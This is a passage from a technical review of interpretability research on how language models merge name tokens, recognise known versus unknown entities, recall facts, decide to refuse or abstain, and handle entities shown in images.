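For Llama2-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 on words in sentences, and it fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the labels. Leaving out the middle 60% of words made the task easier than it would be in practice. The probe may also rely partly on a word's final piece alone. Several of the paper's examples of failed merging end in a single letter, such as "show" and "n" or "media" and "n". The researchers put no word in both the training and test sets, but the same final letter could appear in both.

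A high score means that the pieces are likely to form the intended word, not that the model is familiar with an entity, and the probe's accuracy on names is unknown. Busigin and Pinter excluded names that always span several tokens because there is no single token to compare them with. They leave open whether their two-stage mechanism applies to such names.

There is some indirect evidence that it does. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) traced facts about named subjects and found that the earliest attention layers had a strong effect at the last token of the name in GPT-J, but not in GPT-2 XL. The paper suggests that GPT-J recognises the name as a unit at that point. The two models differ in the same way on ordinary words. Copying the residual stream after layer 1 closed 83% of the gap in GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, and 2% in GPT-2 XL, which uses learned positions.

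However, a full name usually consists of separate words. Joining "Men" and "nea" into "Mennea" resembles joining "po" and "or" into "poor", but joining "Pietro" and "Mennea" may be more like connecting "the" and "cat", where layer 1's attention output had much less effect. The model could therefore assemble the surname several layers before the full name.

### The older account of factual recall

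Research on factual recall began with the later steps. Causal tracing led Meng and colleagues to propose that middle-layer MLPs work as a memory at the last token of a name. Each MLP receives a vector representing the subject (the *key*) and outputs a vector representing some of its properties (the *value*). Attention in later layers then copies the accumulated properties to the end of the prompt.

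Their editing method, ROME, uses this idea directly. If *W* is the MLP's output matrix, **k** the key for the Space Needle and **v** a value that makes the model answer "Paris", the edited matrix is

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(\mathbf v-W\mathbf k)\,(C^{-1}\mathbf k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}\mathbf k)^{\top}\mathbf k}$$

Multiplying it by **k** gives exactly **v**. Including the matrix *C*, which summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, keeps the change small for other inputs. The formula does not show that training puts facts in that layer, and Hase and colleagues later found that tracing poorly predicts where edits work.

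In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information reaches the last token of a prompt. They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and a similar number for GPT-J. Blocking the last token's attention to the name in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the strongest effect in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about which fact is requested before it receives the answer from the name.

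To see what the last token of a name contains, researchers used the logit lens to list the 50 highest-scoring tokens at that position in each layer. Leaving out common words, they counted how many appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share of tokens that did reached nearly 50% in upper layers. GPT-J's list for the quarterback Joe Montana included "NFL", "retired" and "throws".

Geva and colleagues then set the output of ten consecutive MLPs at that position to zero in GPT-2 XL. Removing early MLPs reduced the share of related tokens by about 88%, while removing attention reduced it by less than 30%. They concluded that early MLPs store facts too, not only the middle ones.

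Busigin and Pinter's results offer another explanation. GPT-2 XL takes until layer 14 to merge an ordinary word split into three pieces, and until layer 17 for one split into four. Removing ten early MLPs could therefore prevent the model from assembling the name, which would leave later layers without a usable key for retrieving the facts, even if they stored all of them. The strongest effect in Meng and colleagues' tracing, at layer 15 of the same model, also occurs where merging would be finishing. Neither experiment distinguishes well between assembling a name and retrieving what the model knows about it.

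The evidence for extraction by attention is more direct. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's output at the end of the prompt had the model's eventual answer as its top token for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for the MLPs. Before extraction, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average at the name's position, so attention was selecting it from many candidates. In 30.2% of these extractions, an attention head's weights linked a token of the name to the answer, so a head can store part of the fact as well as move it.

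In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. They reduced the process to five MLP layers, which turn the sum of the name's token vectors into a representation of the sport. The reduced model was right for 86% of athletes in a filtered dataset, but the researchers could not explain how its neurons produced the answer. The reduced model takes raw tokens as input and outputs the sport, so a language model may combine a name's tokens and retrieve an attribute in one process.

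Later work has kept the broad sequence but found more variation in how models carry it out. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up. For Mennea, one mechanism might promote anything connected with him and another might promote countries. The model would then answer "Italy" because both mechanisms promote it. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen models rely more on attention.

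### Whether an entity's representation is ever complete

In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) found no clear layer at which the model has finished assembling the entity, although the sequence implies that there is one.

The main experiment fed the vector at the last token of a name back into the model, along with a second vector trained to make the model write out the name. Phi-2, a 32-layer model, reproduced up to about 65% of names exactly from middle-layer vectors, compared with 33% from the last token's starting vector. For random three-token sequences, it reproduced at most 9%. When the model was also given the original sentence, accuracy on names rose to 93%. The last token's vector therefore often lacks part of the name, which the model can still copy from the text.

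Exact matching is a strict test. The recorded failures include "Peter Huber" for "Guenther Huber", where the model kept the surname but named the wrong person, and "Yangon" for "Rangoon", which are names for the same city. In the Yangon case, the vector identified the entity without preserving the wording, so the exact-match score cannot show when identification is complete.

The claim that there is no clear location comes from two smaller tests. In one, Morand and colleagues compared the name's final vector with the output of every attention and MLP block. No layer stood out in the one example they show, a prompt about the footballer João Manuel Pinto, which they describe as typical. In the other, they set one block at a time to zero and measured how similar the name's vector was to the original. Removing a block made a difference only in the first layer.

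These tests could easily have missed a place where the entity becomes complete. If several layers can do the same work, removing one changes little. Geva and colleagues' removal of ten at once is less open to this problem. Cosine similarity is also insensitive to small but important parts of a vector. Suppose the part that identifies the person has length 1 and everything else in the vector has length 10, at right angles to it. Removing the identifying part leaves a cosine of

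$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2+1^2}}\approx 0.995$$

although the person is no longer identifiable. A better test would use the researchers' own main method and check after each removal whether the model could still write the name. They would also have to separate names by length, because an average over names that merge at layers 2, 5 and 6 would look gradual even if each merged abruptly.

Morand and colleagues may still be right that a model builds an entity gradually, and the slow merging in models with learned positions is consistent with this. But their measurements do not rule out that the process finishes at a definite point for each name.

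### When merging is already memory

Merging could be seen as the perceptual part of the sequence and enrichment as the part that depends on memory. For ordinary words, some of the merging does seem to work without memorised token pairs. The tokenizer would not normally split "poor" into "po" and "or", so the model would have had little chance to memorise that pair. To merge the two, it must use what it has learned about spelling, although it also learned the word "poor" in training. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models also merge tokens into fragments that are not whole words, and describes their internal vocabulary as built from such fragments.

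Names give a model more opportunity to memorise the merging of tokens itself. The tokenizer usually splits "Pietro Mennea" the same way, so an early MLP could learn that exact combination, like the hypothetical unit for "LeBron James". Morand and colleagues found that a name's frequency in training data was a better predictor than its number of tokens of whether the model could write it out. For frequent names, the vector at the last token often encoded the whole name, almost as if the name were a single word in the vocabulary. For rare names it often did not, even though the researchers could train a vector to encode almost any name. But reproducing a name from one vector may itself require memory, so a poor result for a rare name does not prove that the model failed to merge its tokens.

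Scaling the output of layer 1's MLP cannot show whether merging is a lookup. Busigin and Pinter argue that it is not, because canonicity rose smoothly as they scaled the output up from zero to its normal strength, then declined beyond it. A lookup would produce the same curve. Suppose the vector before the MLP is (1, 0), the MLP retrieves a stored vector (0, 1), and the whole word is represented by (1, 1). Adding the stored vector at strengths of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 gives cosine similarities with (1, 1) of 0.71, 0.95, 1 and 0.95. Gradually changing the MLP's input would be more informative.

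The strongest evidence for early lookup comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, who searched seven language models for single MLP neurons that respond consistently to one entity. They gave each model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and ranked the neurons at the last token of the name by

$$S=\frac{\bar z^{\,2}}{\mathrm{sd}(z)}$$

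where *z* is a neuron's activation relative to its usual level on unrelated prompts, and the bar and sd denote its mean and standard deviation over the prompts about the entity. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of 200 popular entities.

Reversing and amplifying the activation of the top neuron for Barack Obama reduced the model's recall of facts about him to 12% of its normal level, but hardly affected its recall of facts about Trump. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. The researchers also replaced names with "X" and activated the matching neuron at that position. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the best activation strength separately for each entity, which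 probably inflates the 63.3% figure.

Some of these neurons may detect a word instead of an entity. The score compares an entity only with unrelated prompts, so it does not penalise a neuron that also responds to similar names. In the paper's list, Japan shares a neuron with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy, and the names in each pair end in the same word. The Troy neuron passed the suppression test for the city but not for Helen. But "FBI" and the bureau's full name led to the same neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts, so those neurons cannot be detecting just one particular word.

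The result is also much weaker in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, only 40 of the 200 neurons passed the suppression test, and only five of those could restore facts when activated. Even within the Qwen family, a neuron that helps identify someone does not necessarily store the facts about them, so the finding that these models recall facts mainly through attention could also be correct.

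At least in Qwen2.5-7B, the earliest step specific to an entity may already be memorised recognition, though attention probably combines the tokens in much the same way for every name. Yona and colleagues tested only popular entities. If Obama's neuron also responded to "Michelle Obama" and to an invented person with the same surname, it would be detecting the surname rather than the person. A stronger test would be to train two networks on invented people, as in the Mara Quill example, with the famous names in one network made rare in the other. If the early MLPs responded differently to the same name in the two networks before any attribute was readable, exposure would have changed how the tokens are merged.

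## Signals that separate known from unknown names

Each neuron that Yona and colleagues found responds to one entity, or at least to one name. In Gemma 2, more general components separate known names, such as LeBron James, from unknown ones, such as the invented Wilson Brown. The component for known names responds to both LeBron James and San Francisco, so it signals that a name is familiar without identifying the entity.

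### Components that fire on almost any known name

Ferrando and colleagues found these components with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from a much larger set:

$$\mathbf x\approx \mathbf b+\sum_j a_j\,\mathbf d_j$$

For each input, most of the weights *a* are zero. Each direction **d** is called a *latent*, and it *fires* when its weight is above zero. Many latents correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone, so researchers use them to look for interpretable signals.

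The entities were basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. The labels are the ones described earlier, with at least two attributes right for a known entity and none for an unknown one, and the researchers discarded everything in between. At the last token of each name, they computed a *separation score* for every latent in every layer:

$$s_j=\frac{\text{known names on which latent } j \text{ fires}}{\text{all known names}}-\frac{\text{unknown names on which latent } j \text{ fires}}{\text{all unknown names}}$$

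A latent that fires on 90 of 100 known names and 5 of 100 unknown ones scores 0.85, the first rate minus the second. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for latents that detect unknown names. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off.

To find latents that work for every type of entity, the researchers took each latent's lowest score across the four types, so a latent that scored 0.9 for players but 0.3 for songs would count as 0.3. The best of these lowest scores also rose towards the middle layers, so latents in early layers tended to be specialised and those in middle layers more general. The researchers excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random text, then kept the best remaining latent for known names and the best for unknown ones.

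The unknown-name latent fires on "Michael Joordan", on a film called "20 Angry Men" and on a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", each of which differs from a famous name by one letter, number or word. A signal based on the general look of a name should hardly change in these cases. These are only illustrations, and the paper does not measure how often such small changes have this effect.

A latent that separates known from unknown names for players, cities and songs may still combine the results of many separate memories, so the recognition need not be perceptual.

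### What labels based on recall leave open

The weak point of this experiment is that it labels entities by whether the model can state facts about them, so it cannot distinguish a signal of familiarity from a signal that facts are available. A singer whose name appeared thousands of times in the training data is labelled unknown if the model gets the singer's attributes wrong.

Suppose 20 of 100 "unknown" entities have names that are familiar to the model, even though it can't recall facts about them. A latent that tracked familiarity perfectly would fire on all the known names and on those 20, for a separation score of 0.8. A latent that tracked available facts but missed a fifth of the known names would get the same score. Discarding the entities with only one correct attribute removes many of the cases that might distinguish the two latents.

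Ferrando and colleagues tested the known-name and unknown-name latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name latents fired more often on these titles and the known-name latents less often, which rules out a signal that responds to any real title. But the models had neither been trained on these titles nor learned facts about the songs, so the latents could be tracking either familiarity with a name or knowledge of facts about it.

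Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, based their labels on exposure instead. They used Pythia and compared real names with invented ones of a similar background, such as Australian-sounding replacements for the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper. They counted how often a sample of the names appeared in the training data. Across the kinds of fact they tested, the median count ranged from 112 to 1,989 for real names and from 0 to 2 for invented names.

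A linear probe at the last token of the name separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. It performed best just before the middle of the network. The labels did not depend on whether the model could recall facts about an entity, so the signal does not require the model to answer questions about that entity correctly. But famous names differ from invented ones both in how often the model has seen them and in how many facts are available about them. Another language model wrote the invented names, and it may have favoured certain kinds of name, which the probe could have learned to detect.

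Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, also avoided relying on recall. They reused the separation score but took known names from Wikipedia and unknown names from a collection of invented people. They then changed the model's weights so that a known person, such as the novelist Stephen King, would activate the unknown-name latents instead of the known-name ones. The altered model answered fewer questions about the targeted people correctly.

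They regard this as genuine forgetting, in contrast to methods that only discourage certain answers and leave the latents largely unchanged. But their result does not show that the facts are gone, because a model can still store facts it no longer outputs. Checking this would require probing the altered model for King's attributes.

### Famous, obscure and invented Polish names

Comparing famous names with obscure real ones is a harder test because neither group is invented. Brzezinka did this with the Bielik models, adding cities, writers and musicians to the athletes described earlier, again with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. This study and the follow-up described below are preprints by a single author, and neither has been independently replicated.

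Brzezinka measured how widely activity spreads over the units inside an MLP. If *a* is the activation of each unit, the share of unit *i* and two measures of concentration are

$$p_i=\frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},\qquad \mathrm{IPR}=\sum_i p_i^2,\qquad S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

If four units are equally active, the *inverse participation ratio* (IPR) is 0.25 and the entropy *S* is 1.39. If one unit has all the activity, the IPR is 1 and *S* is 0. Neither measure needs labelled examples, although choosing the best layer does. Brzezinka measured both at the last token of the whole prompt, which asks in Polish who the person is and requests a one-sentence answer.

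For athletes, the better measure gave these results across the four models. The token-count column shows how well token count alone separates the same groups.

| Comparison | AUROC from activations | AUROC from token count, two smaller models | AUROC from token count, two larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95–0.98 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.97–1.00 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
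| Obscure and invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Famous and obscure names separated at 0.96–1.00 across all four categories. The odd look of invented strings cannot explain this, and in the larger models neither can token count. Famous names may still be made of more common parts than obscure ones, because the study did not match names on this.

If the signal reflected only familiarity and the models knew neither group, the contrast between obscure and invented names should be near 0.5. It is 0.70–0.82, which Brzezinka treats as an upper limit on how much spelling and plausibility could contribute to separating famous from invented names. This limit is not strict, because in the smaller models token count, a surface cue, separates famous from invented names better than it separates obscure from invented ones.

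Brzezinka also ran a permutation test with 10,000 shuffles, choosing the layer and measure again for each one. The AUROC was below about 0.70–0.72 in 95% of these shuffles, and below 0.72–0.74 in 95% of the 1,000 shuffles run for a linear probe. These values are high for data with no signal, but the main results are well above them. When Brzezinka chose the layer on half the names and tested on the other half, the AUROC was still 0.93–0.97 for the activity measures and 0.98–0.99 for the probe.

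Question wording can affect how well probes transfer between categories. Probes trained on one category of people worked almost perfectly on other categories of people, but transfer involving cities was sometimes poor, with an AUROC of only 0.64 from cities to athletes in one model. The Polish prompts used "who is" for people and "what is" for cities, so the wording differed along with the category. Brzezinka repeated the test on writers and cities with a neutral question, "What do you know about…?", and the AUROC from writers to cities rose to at least 0.999 in all four models. From cities to writers it was still only 0.82 in the two larger models, which the wording does not explain.

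### Familiarity is not reliability

Under strict grading, Bielik's fully correct answers about the 42 famous athletes rose from 0 to 19 with model size, but the AUROC of the familiarity signal hardly changed, from 0.95 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. The familiarity of a name is therefore a poor guide to whether a model of this size can describe the person correctly. Familiarity itself may still grow with model size, because an AUROC already near 1 has almost no room to rise.

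A direct test of whether the activations reveal an error has to compare right and wrong answers about equally famous people. Brzezinka did this within the 42 famous athletes, with inconsistent results. In the largest model, a probe scored 0.93 under the lenient grading, but only nine athletes were in the wrong-answer group. In the smallest model, where one version of the grading gave the most even split (23 wrong, 19 right), the probe scored 0.58, lower than the 0.68 it scored on shuffled labels.

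*Semantic entropy* seemed to do better. The model answers the same question several times, and the answers are grouped by meaning to measure how much they vary. Brzezinka reports an AUROC of 0.87 for detecting wrong answers in the largest model and concludes that semantic entropy succeeds where the activity measures fail. But that figure covers all 126 athletes, not just the famous ones.

The difference matters a great deal. Suppose all 84 obscure and invented athletes count as wrong, along with the 23 famous ones that failed the strict grading. A score that perfectly recognised fame but guessed at random among the famous athletes would reach

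$$\frac{84\times1+23\times0.5}{84+23}\approx0.89$$

This is slightly above the reported value, so the result does not show that semantic entropy detects errors about famous people.

The same concern applies to a latent that Ferrando and colleagues found in an earlier chat version of Gemma. It distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73, and in ordinary text it fired on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information. The researchers removed questions the model refused to answer but did not match the remaining entities on fame. If most errors concerned obscure entities, the latent could have been detecting unfamiliarity instead of error.

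*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, an informal report, extends Ferrando and colleagues' work beyond English. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, but strengthening or weakening its entity-recognition components still affected the answer as usual, so the mechanism works on false associations as well as true ones.

### Popularity and further training in Polish

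If the signal reflects exposure, it should get stronger as exposure increases. The follow-up study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tests this with 1,200 real Polish entities, split evenly across ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. Brzezinka trained a probe in each of twelve models to separate entities in the three most popular levels from invented ones, then checked whether the probe's score rose with popularity across all the real entities.

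| Model family | Training in Polish | Rank correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik, 4 models | Developed for Polish | 0.35–0.57 |
| PLLuM, 3 models | Further training on Polish text | 0.28–0.36 |
| Gemma-4, 2 models | Multilingual | 0.09 |
| Qwen3, 3 models | Multilingual | −0.01 to 0.11 |

An earlier pilot found an average of 0.75, probably in part because its entities were either very famous or very obscure. Such names are easier to put in the right order than names spread over the whole range of fame.

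Model size does not explain the pattern, since the largest Qwen3 model has 14 billion parameters and scores 0.11, while the smallest Bielik has 1.5 billion and scores 0.35. The pattern is less consistent on the measures of concentrated activity, where the smallest PLLuM model scores about zero and the larger Gemma-4 scores 0.19.

Probes on the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models separated real from invented names with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.86, but much of this separation could come from how real Polish names are spelled. A classifier that saw only the letters of each name reached 0.79. The probes also scored the most popular real names only slightly higher than those of people whose pages almost nobody reads, whereas exposure should have produced a clearer rise. Bielik's AUROC of 0.93 is harder to explain by spelling, and its probe scores do rise with popularity.

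Two PLLuM models allow a comparison closer to an experiment, because they are existing models trained further on Polish text. The correlation rose from 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo-12B to 0.28 in its descendant, and from 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.36 in its descendant. The two models in each pair have the same design, tokenizer and size, so these cannot explain the increase.

This is the best evidence in either study that exposure shapes the signal, but the exposure was to Polish text as a whole. Further training could have taught the models about particular people or made them better at processing Polish names in general. The PLLuM models had also been tuned to follow instructions, which may account for some of the change. Adding training documents about a randomly chosen half of the entities, then comparing the two halves, would isolate the effect of exposure to individual entities.

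Brzezinka also tested whether the signal depended on the language of the question. Probes trained on Polish questions kept 96–101% of their performance on English questions about the same names, and vice versa. When the names were also new, probes on Bielik kept 98–100%, but those on Gemma-4 kept only 74–93%. Part of the apparent transfer in Gemma-4 therefore depended on reusing the names. The names stayed Polish throughout, so the test does not cover translated names.

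### From the signal to a refusal

A model could contain a familiarity signal that doesn't affect its behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues tested for an effect by adding a latent's direction to the activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question. The autoencoders came from the base model, but the team added the directions in the chat version, which its developers had trained to decline some questions.

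Adding the unknown-name direction made the smallest Gemma 2 model refuse nearly all of 100 test questions about unknown entities. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly. Altering the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction sharply reduced refusals, which suggests that the model normally uses this direction. Random latents served as a comparison. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1.

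The added vector was very large, about twice as long as the activation vector it joined. If the two were at right angles, the cosine between the original and altered vectors would be only

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2^2}}\approx0.45$$

so the change may have gone well beyond anything a real name produces. Removing the direction from the weights is better evidence about normal behaviour, because it does not push the activations to an extreme.

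The signal probably affects the answer through the attention heads that extract attributes. These heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the known-name direction increased it. The signal may therefore control whether stored facts reach the answer, as well as whether the model refuses.

Brzezinka's follow-up used Gemma-4-12B, the only one of four models whose answers it checked that ever refused. The familiarity direction was the difference between the average activations for famous athletes and for the other two groups at layer 30. Adding or subtracting it changed the refusal rate dramatically:

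| Change along the familiarity direction | Famous | Obscure | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 81% | 64% |
| Towards familiar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Towards unfamiliar | 100% | – | – |

The changes were much smaller than in Ferrando and colleagues' experiment, about 13% of the activation vector's length in the second row and 39% in the third. Random directions of the same length never caused a refusal, and at higher strengths they turned the output into nonsense. With the familiar direction added, the model fluently invented biographies for people who do not exist.

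Brzezinka built a separate refusal direction at layer 44 from the difference between refused and answered questions about obscure and invented athletes. This direction was nearly orthogonal to the familiarity direction (cosine −0.14). Subtracting it halved refusals for those two groups, but adding it had no effect for famous athletes. Familiarity and refusal therefore seem to be distinct in this model, although changing familiarity strongly affects refusal.

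The experiment shows that the familiarity direction can control refusals, which the detection direction in Galeone and colleagues' study largely failed to do. It leaves open whether the model's own familiarity signal normally determines when it refuses. Brzezinka applied the change at every position, including the words of the answer, and tested it on the same athletes used to derive the direction. The direction might also contain other differences between the groups, such as spelling.

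Refusal depends on more than familiarity even in this model. In a broader set of questions, Gemma-4-12B refused 52–64% of the time for real people but only 3% for cities. Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 never refused in 1,600 answers each, although probes detected invented names in all three models. Srinivas and colleagues found similar behaviour in Pythia, which usually completed sentences about invented people with a specific place instead of a safer phrase such as "his hometown".

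Anthropic published a related account of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to the summary in *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model tends to refuse by default, and "known entity" features suppress this tendency. The model could then give invented answers when those features fire for a name it has learned too little about. For example, it might invent a birthplace for a person whose name is familiar but whose birthplace it never learned.

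The account differs slightly from the one for Gemma 2, where the unknown-name latent had the stronger effect. Both accounts could describe the same mechanism if the unknown-name latent is active for names by default and recognition switches it off. Testing this would require weakening the known-name components in Gemma 2 and checking whether the unknown-name latent then fires.

### When the question has no answer

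A model should sometimes decline to answer even when it recognises the entity. It may have learned everything on record about LeBron James and still have no basis for saying what he will eat for dinner next Tuesday. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from five families on unanswerable questions, such as ones with no definite answer or with a necessary document missing.

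At the last token of the prompt, they measured the gap between the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer and the highest-scoring one that would begin an admission of ignorance:

$$\Delta=z_{\text{answer}}-z_{\text{abstain}}$$

A positive gap means the model is about to answer. The gap's sign matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases. The gap separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. The models often had some information that a question was unanswerable but answered anyway.

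The researchers gave every attention head and MLP an adjustable gate to find the components responsible. They tuned the gates to raise the gap for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones, while pushing all the gates first towards open and then towards closed. The circuit consisted of the components whose gates did not move as pushed, typically about 5% of the total. Nguyen and colleagues describe some of these components, mostly in earlier layers, as promoting commitment to an answer, and others as late corrections that promote abstention but are often too weak.

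These descriptions go further than the method supports. A gate stays open if its component raises the gap more for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, and stays closed if the reverse is true. The "commitment" components are therefore the ones that help distinguish the two kinds of question. Removing them lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.17 and turned many abstentions into answers. If these components simply encouraged answering, removing them would be expected to produce fewer answers. Removing the "abstention" components also produced more answers, so they do push towards abstaining overall. But the AUROC hardly changed, so they may encourage abstention in general instead of responding to unanswerable questions.

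The total gap changed in a similar way for wrongly answered and correctly declined questions until about 80% of the way through the network, then fell sharply for the declined ones. This drop shows when abstention becomes visible in the scores for output words. Like the logit lens, the gap can miss information that earlier layers hold in another form.

### Depths that answer different questions

The layer numbers in these studies are not comparable because the studies measure signals at different tokens. A signal at the last token of a name reflects what the model has computed from the name and the words before it. Attention must then carry that signal to the last token of the prompt, so it appears there in a later layer, mixed with signals that prepare the answer.

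| Study | Where it read the activations | What it measured | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | End of the name | Best latent for known or unknown names | Levels off at about layer 9 of 26 |
| Srinivas and colleagues | End of the name | Best linear probe | Just before the middle |
| Brzezinka, Bielik | End of the prompt | Probe near its ceiling | From about 20% |
| Brzezinka, Bielik | End of the prompt | Entropy of MLP activity near its highest | 48–77% |
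| *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Gemma-4-12B | End of the prompt | Best layers for familiarity, athletes | 64–71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | End of the prompt | Shift towards abstaining | After about 80% |

The signal appears by 20% depth at the end of the prompt in Bielik, but only by about 35% depth at the end of the name in Gemma 2. Within one model, it would have to appear at the name before the end of the prompt. The difference more likely comes from the methods, because the probe used on Bielik can combine many weak cues, while a single latent in Gemma 2 has to capture the distinction alone. Bielik's figure also comes from an easy comparison between famous and invented names.

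Even within one study, the layer that best separates known from unknown names can depend on the analysis settings. Brzezinka capped the largest 1% of activations before computing the entropy so that a few extreme units would not dominate. In the smallest Bielik model, capping the largest 5% instead reduced the AUROC at layer 22 from about 0.94 to 0.51, though another layer still reached 0.91.

Reading the signal at the end of the prompt does not remove surface cues either. Brzezinka prefers that position because the name is no longer the current input, but attention can carry information about a name's spelling there as easily as information about its familiarity. A better comparison would apply the same probe to the same names in one model, both at the name and at the end of the prompt. This would show how many layers the signal takes to get from one position to the other, and whether the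 contrast between obscure and invented names weakens as it does.

### Exposure, identity, available facts or truth

The signals, as these studies measured them, do not indicate which entity is named. Ferrando and colleagues chose latents that fire across players, films, cities and songs, and Brzezinka's measures reduce thousands of activations to a single number. The model may well represent the person's identity in the same layer, but finding it would require a different measurement.

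These signals do not track truth either. The signal was almost as strong in the least reliable Bielik model as in the most reliable one, and Gemma 2's recognition components worked on a false location for the Eiffel Tower. The evidence that activations distinguish right from wrong answers about equally famous people is weak, so a familiarity detector should not be used to detect errors.

Exposure explains more of the results than spelling does. The signal separates names that occur in Pythia's training data from names that almost never do. It also correlates with popularity in models trained heavily on Polish, and further Polish training strengthens that relationship. But spelling probably contributes to the contrast with invented names, especially in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Where the signal depends on exposure to particular people, it is a sign of memorised recognition, even if it appears early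 and covers many kinds of entity.

It is harder to tell whether the signal depends on exposure itself or on the facts that usually come with exposure. Bielik's smallest model often identified famous athletes correctly even when it got their honours wrong, so some facts were available. The effect on attribute extraction in Gemma 2 also suggests that the signal is linked to fact retrieval. Exposure and facts are hard to separate using ordinary names, because people mentioned in many texts usually have many recorded facts too.

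Training a model on controlled data about invented people could test whether the signal tracks how often a name appeared in training or which facts the model can produce about the person. One group could appear 1,000 times each in sentences that reveal nothing about them, such as photo credits, and another only 50 times each but in varied biographies. A stronger signal for the first group would point to name frequency, while a stronger signal for the second would point to knowledge about the person.

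## Recognising entities in images

A question about "Robin Williams" gives the model the actor's name. If the question is instead "Who is the spouse of the subject in this image?", shown with his photograph, the model must identify him before it can recall the fact. Researchers can distinguish a failure to identify him from a failure to recall the fact by asking the question both ways and also asking the model to name the person. This is hard to do when the questions use only names.

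Suppose a model identifies a share *i* of the entities it is shown, answers a share *r* of the questions about those correctly, and guesses correctly on a share *g* of the rest. Its accuracy with pictures is

$$\text{accuracy}=i\,r+(1-i)\,g$$

If *i* is 0.4, *r* is 0.6 and *g* is 0.1, the accuracy is 0.30. Suppose the same model answers 70% of the questions correctly when they contain the name, regardless of the entity. Replacing the name with a picture then lowers its accuracy by 40 percentage points overall, but by only 10 points for the entities it identified. Researchers studying the overall loss would mostly find problems with identification, but would find problems with recall if they studied only the identified entities.

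### The cost of replacing a name with a picture

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, measured how much accuracy models lose on factual questions when an entity they can identify is shown in a picture rather than named. They built the POPVQA dataset from 15,395 pictures of popular celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos, with at least two factual questions about each. They first asked each model to name what the picture showed. For the entities it named correctly, they asked the factual questions once with the name and once with the picture.

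| Model | Entities identified | Correct with the name | Correct with the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% |

LLaVA is a family of open models that connect an existing vision encoder, such as CLIP or SigLIP, to an existing language model. The loss reached 18 points in the smallest LLaVA model and was only 4 points in Qwen2-VL. But Qwen2-VL's figure is an average that includes a loss of 12.5 points on celebrities and a gain of 16.8 on paintings. The gain is probably because seeing a painting helps a model guess some of the answers. Context can help with people too, as when a French team shirt suggests that the player speaks French.

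Naming the subject did not always require recognising it by sight. LLaVA-1.5-7B named 343 of the dataset's roughly 590 logos and 294 of its roughly 9,800 celebrities. Many logos include the brand's name, which the model could have read. The pictures came from Wikidata, and some may have been in the models' training data. Ruling out memory for particular pictures would require a comparison network trained without them, as in Meehan and colleagues' test.

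When asked to name someone's spouse or child, the models often named the person in the picture instead. They had identified the person but failed at a later step, which supports the view that failed identification alone does not explain the loss.

### Swapping and freezing the image tokens

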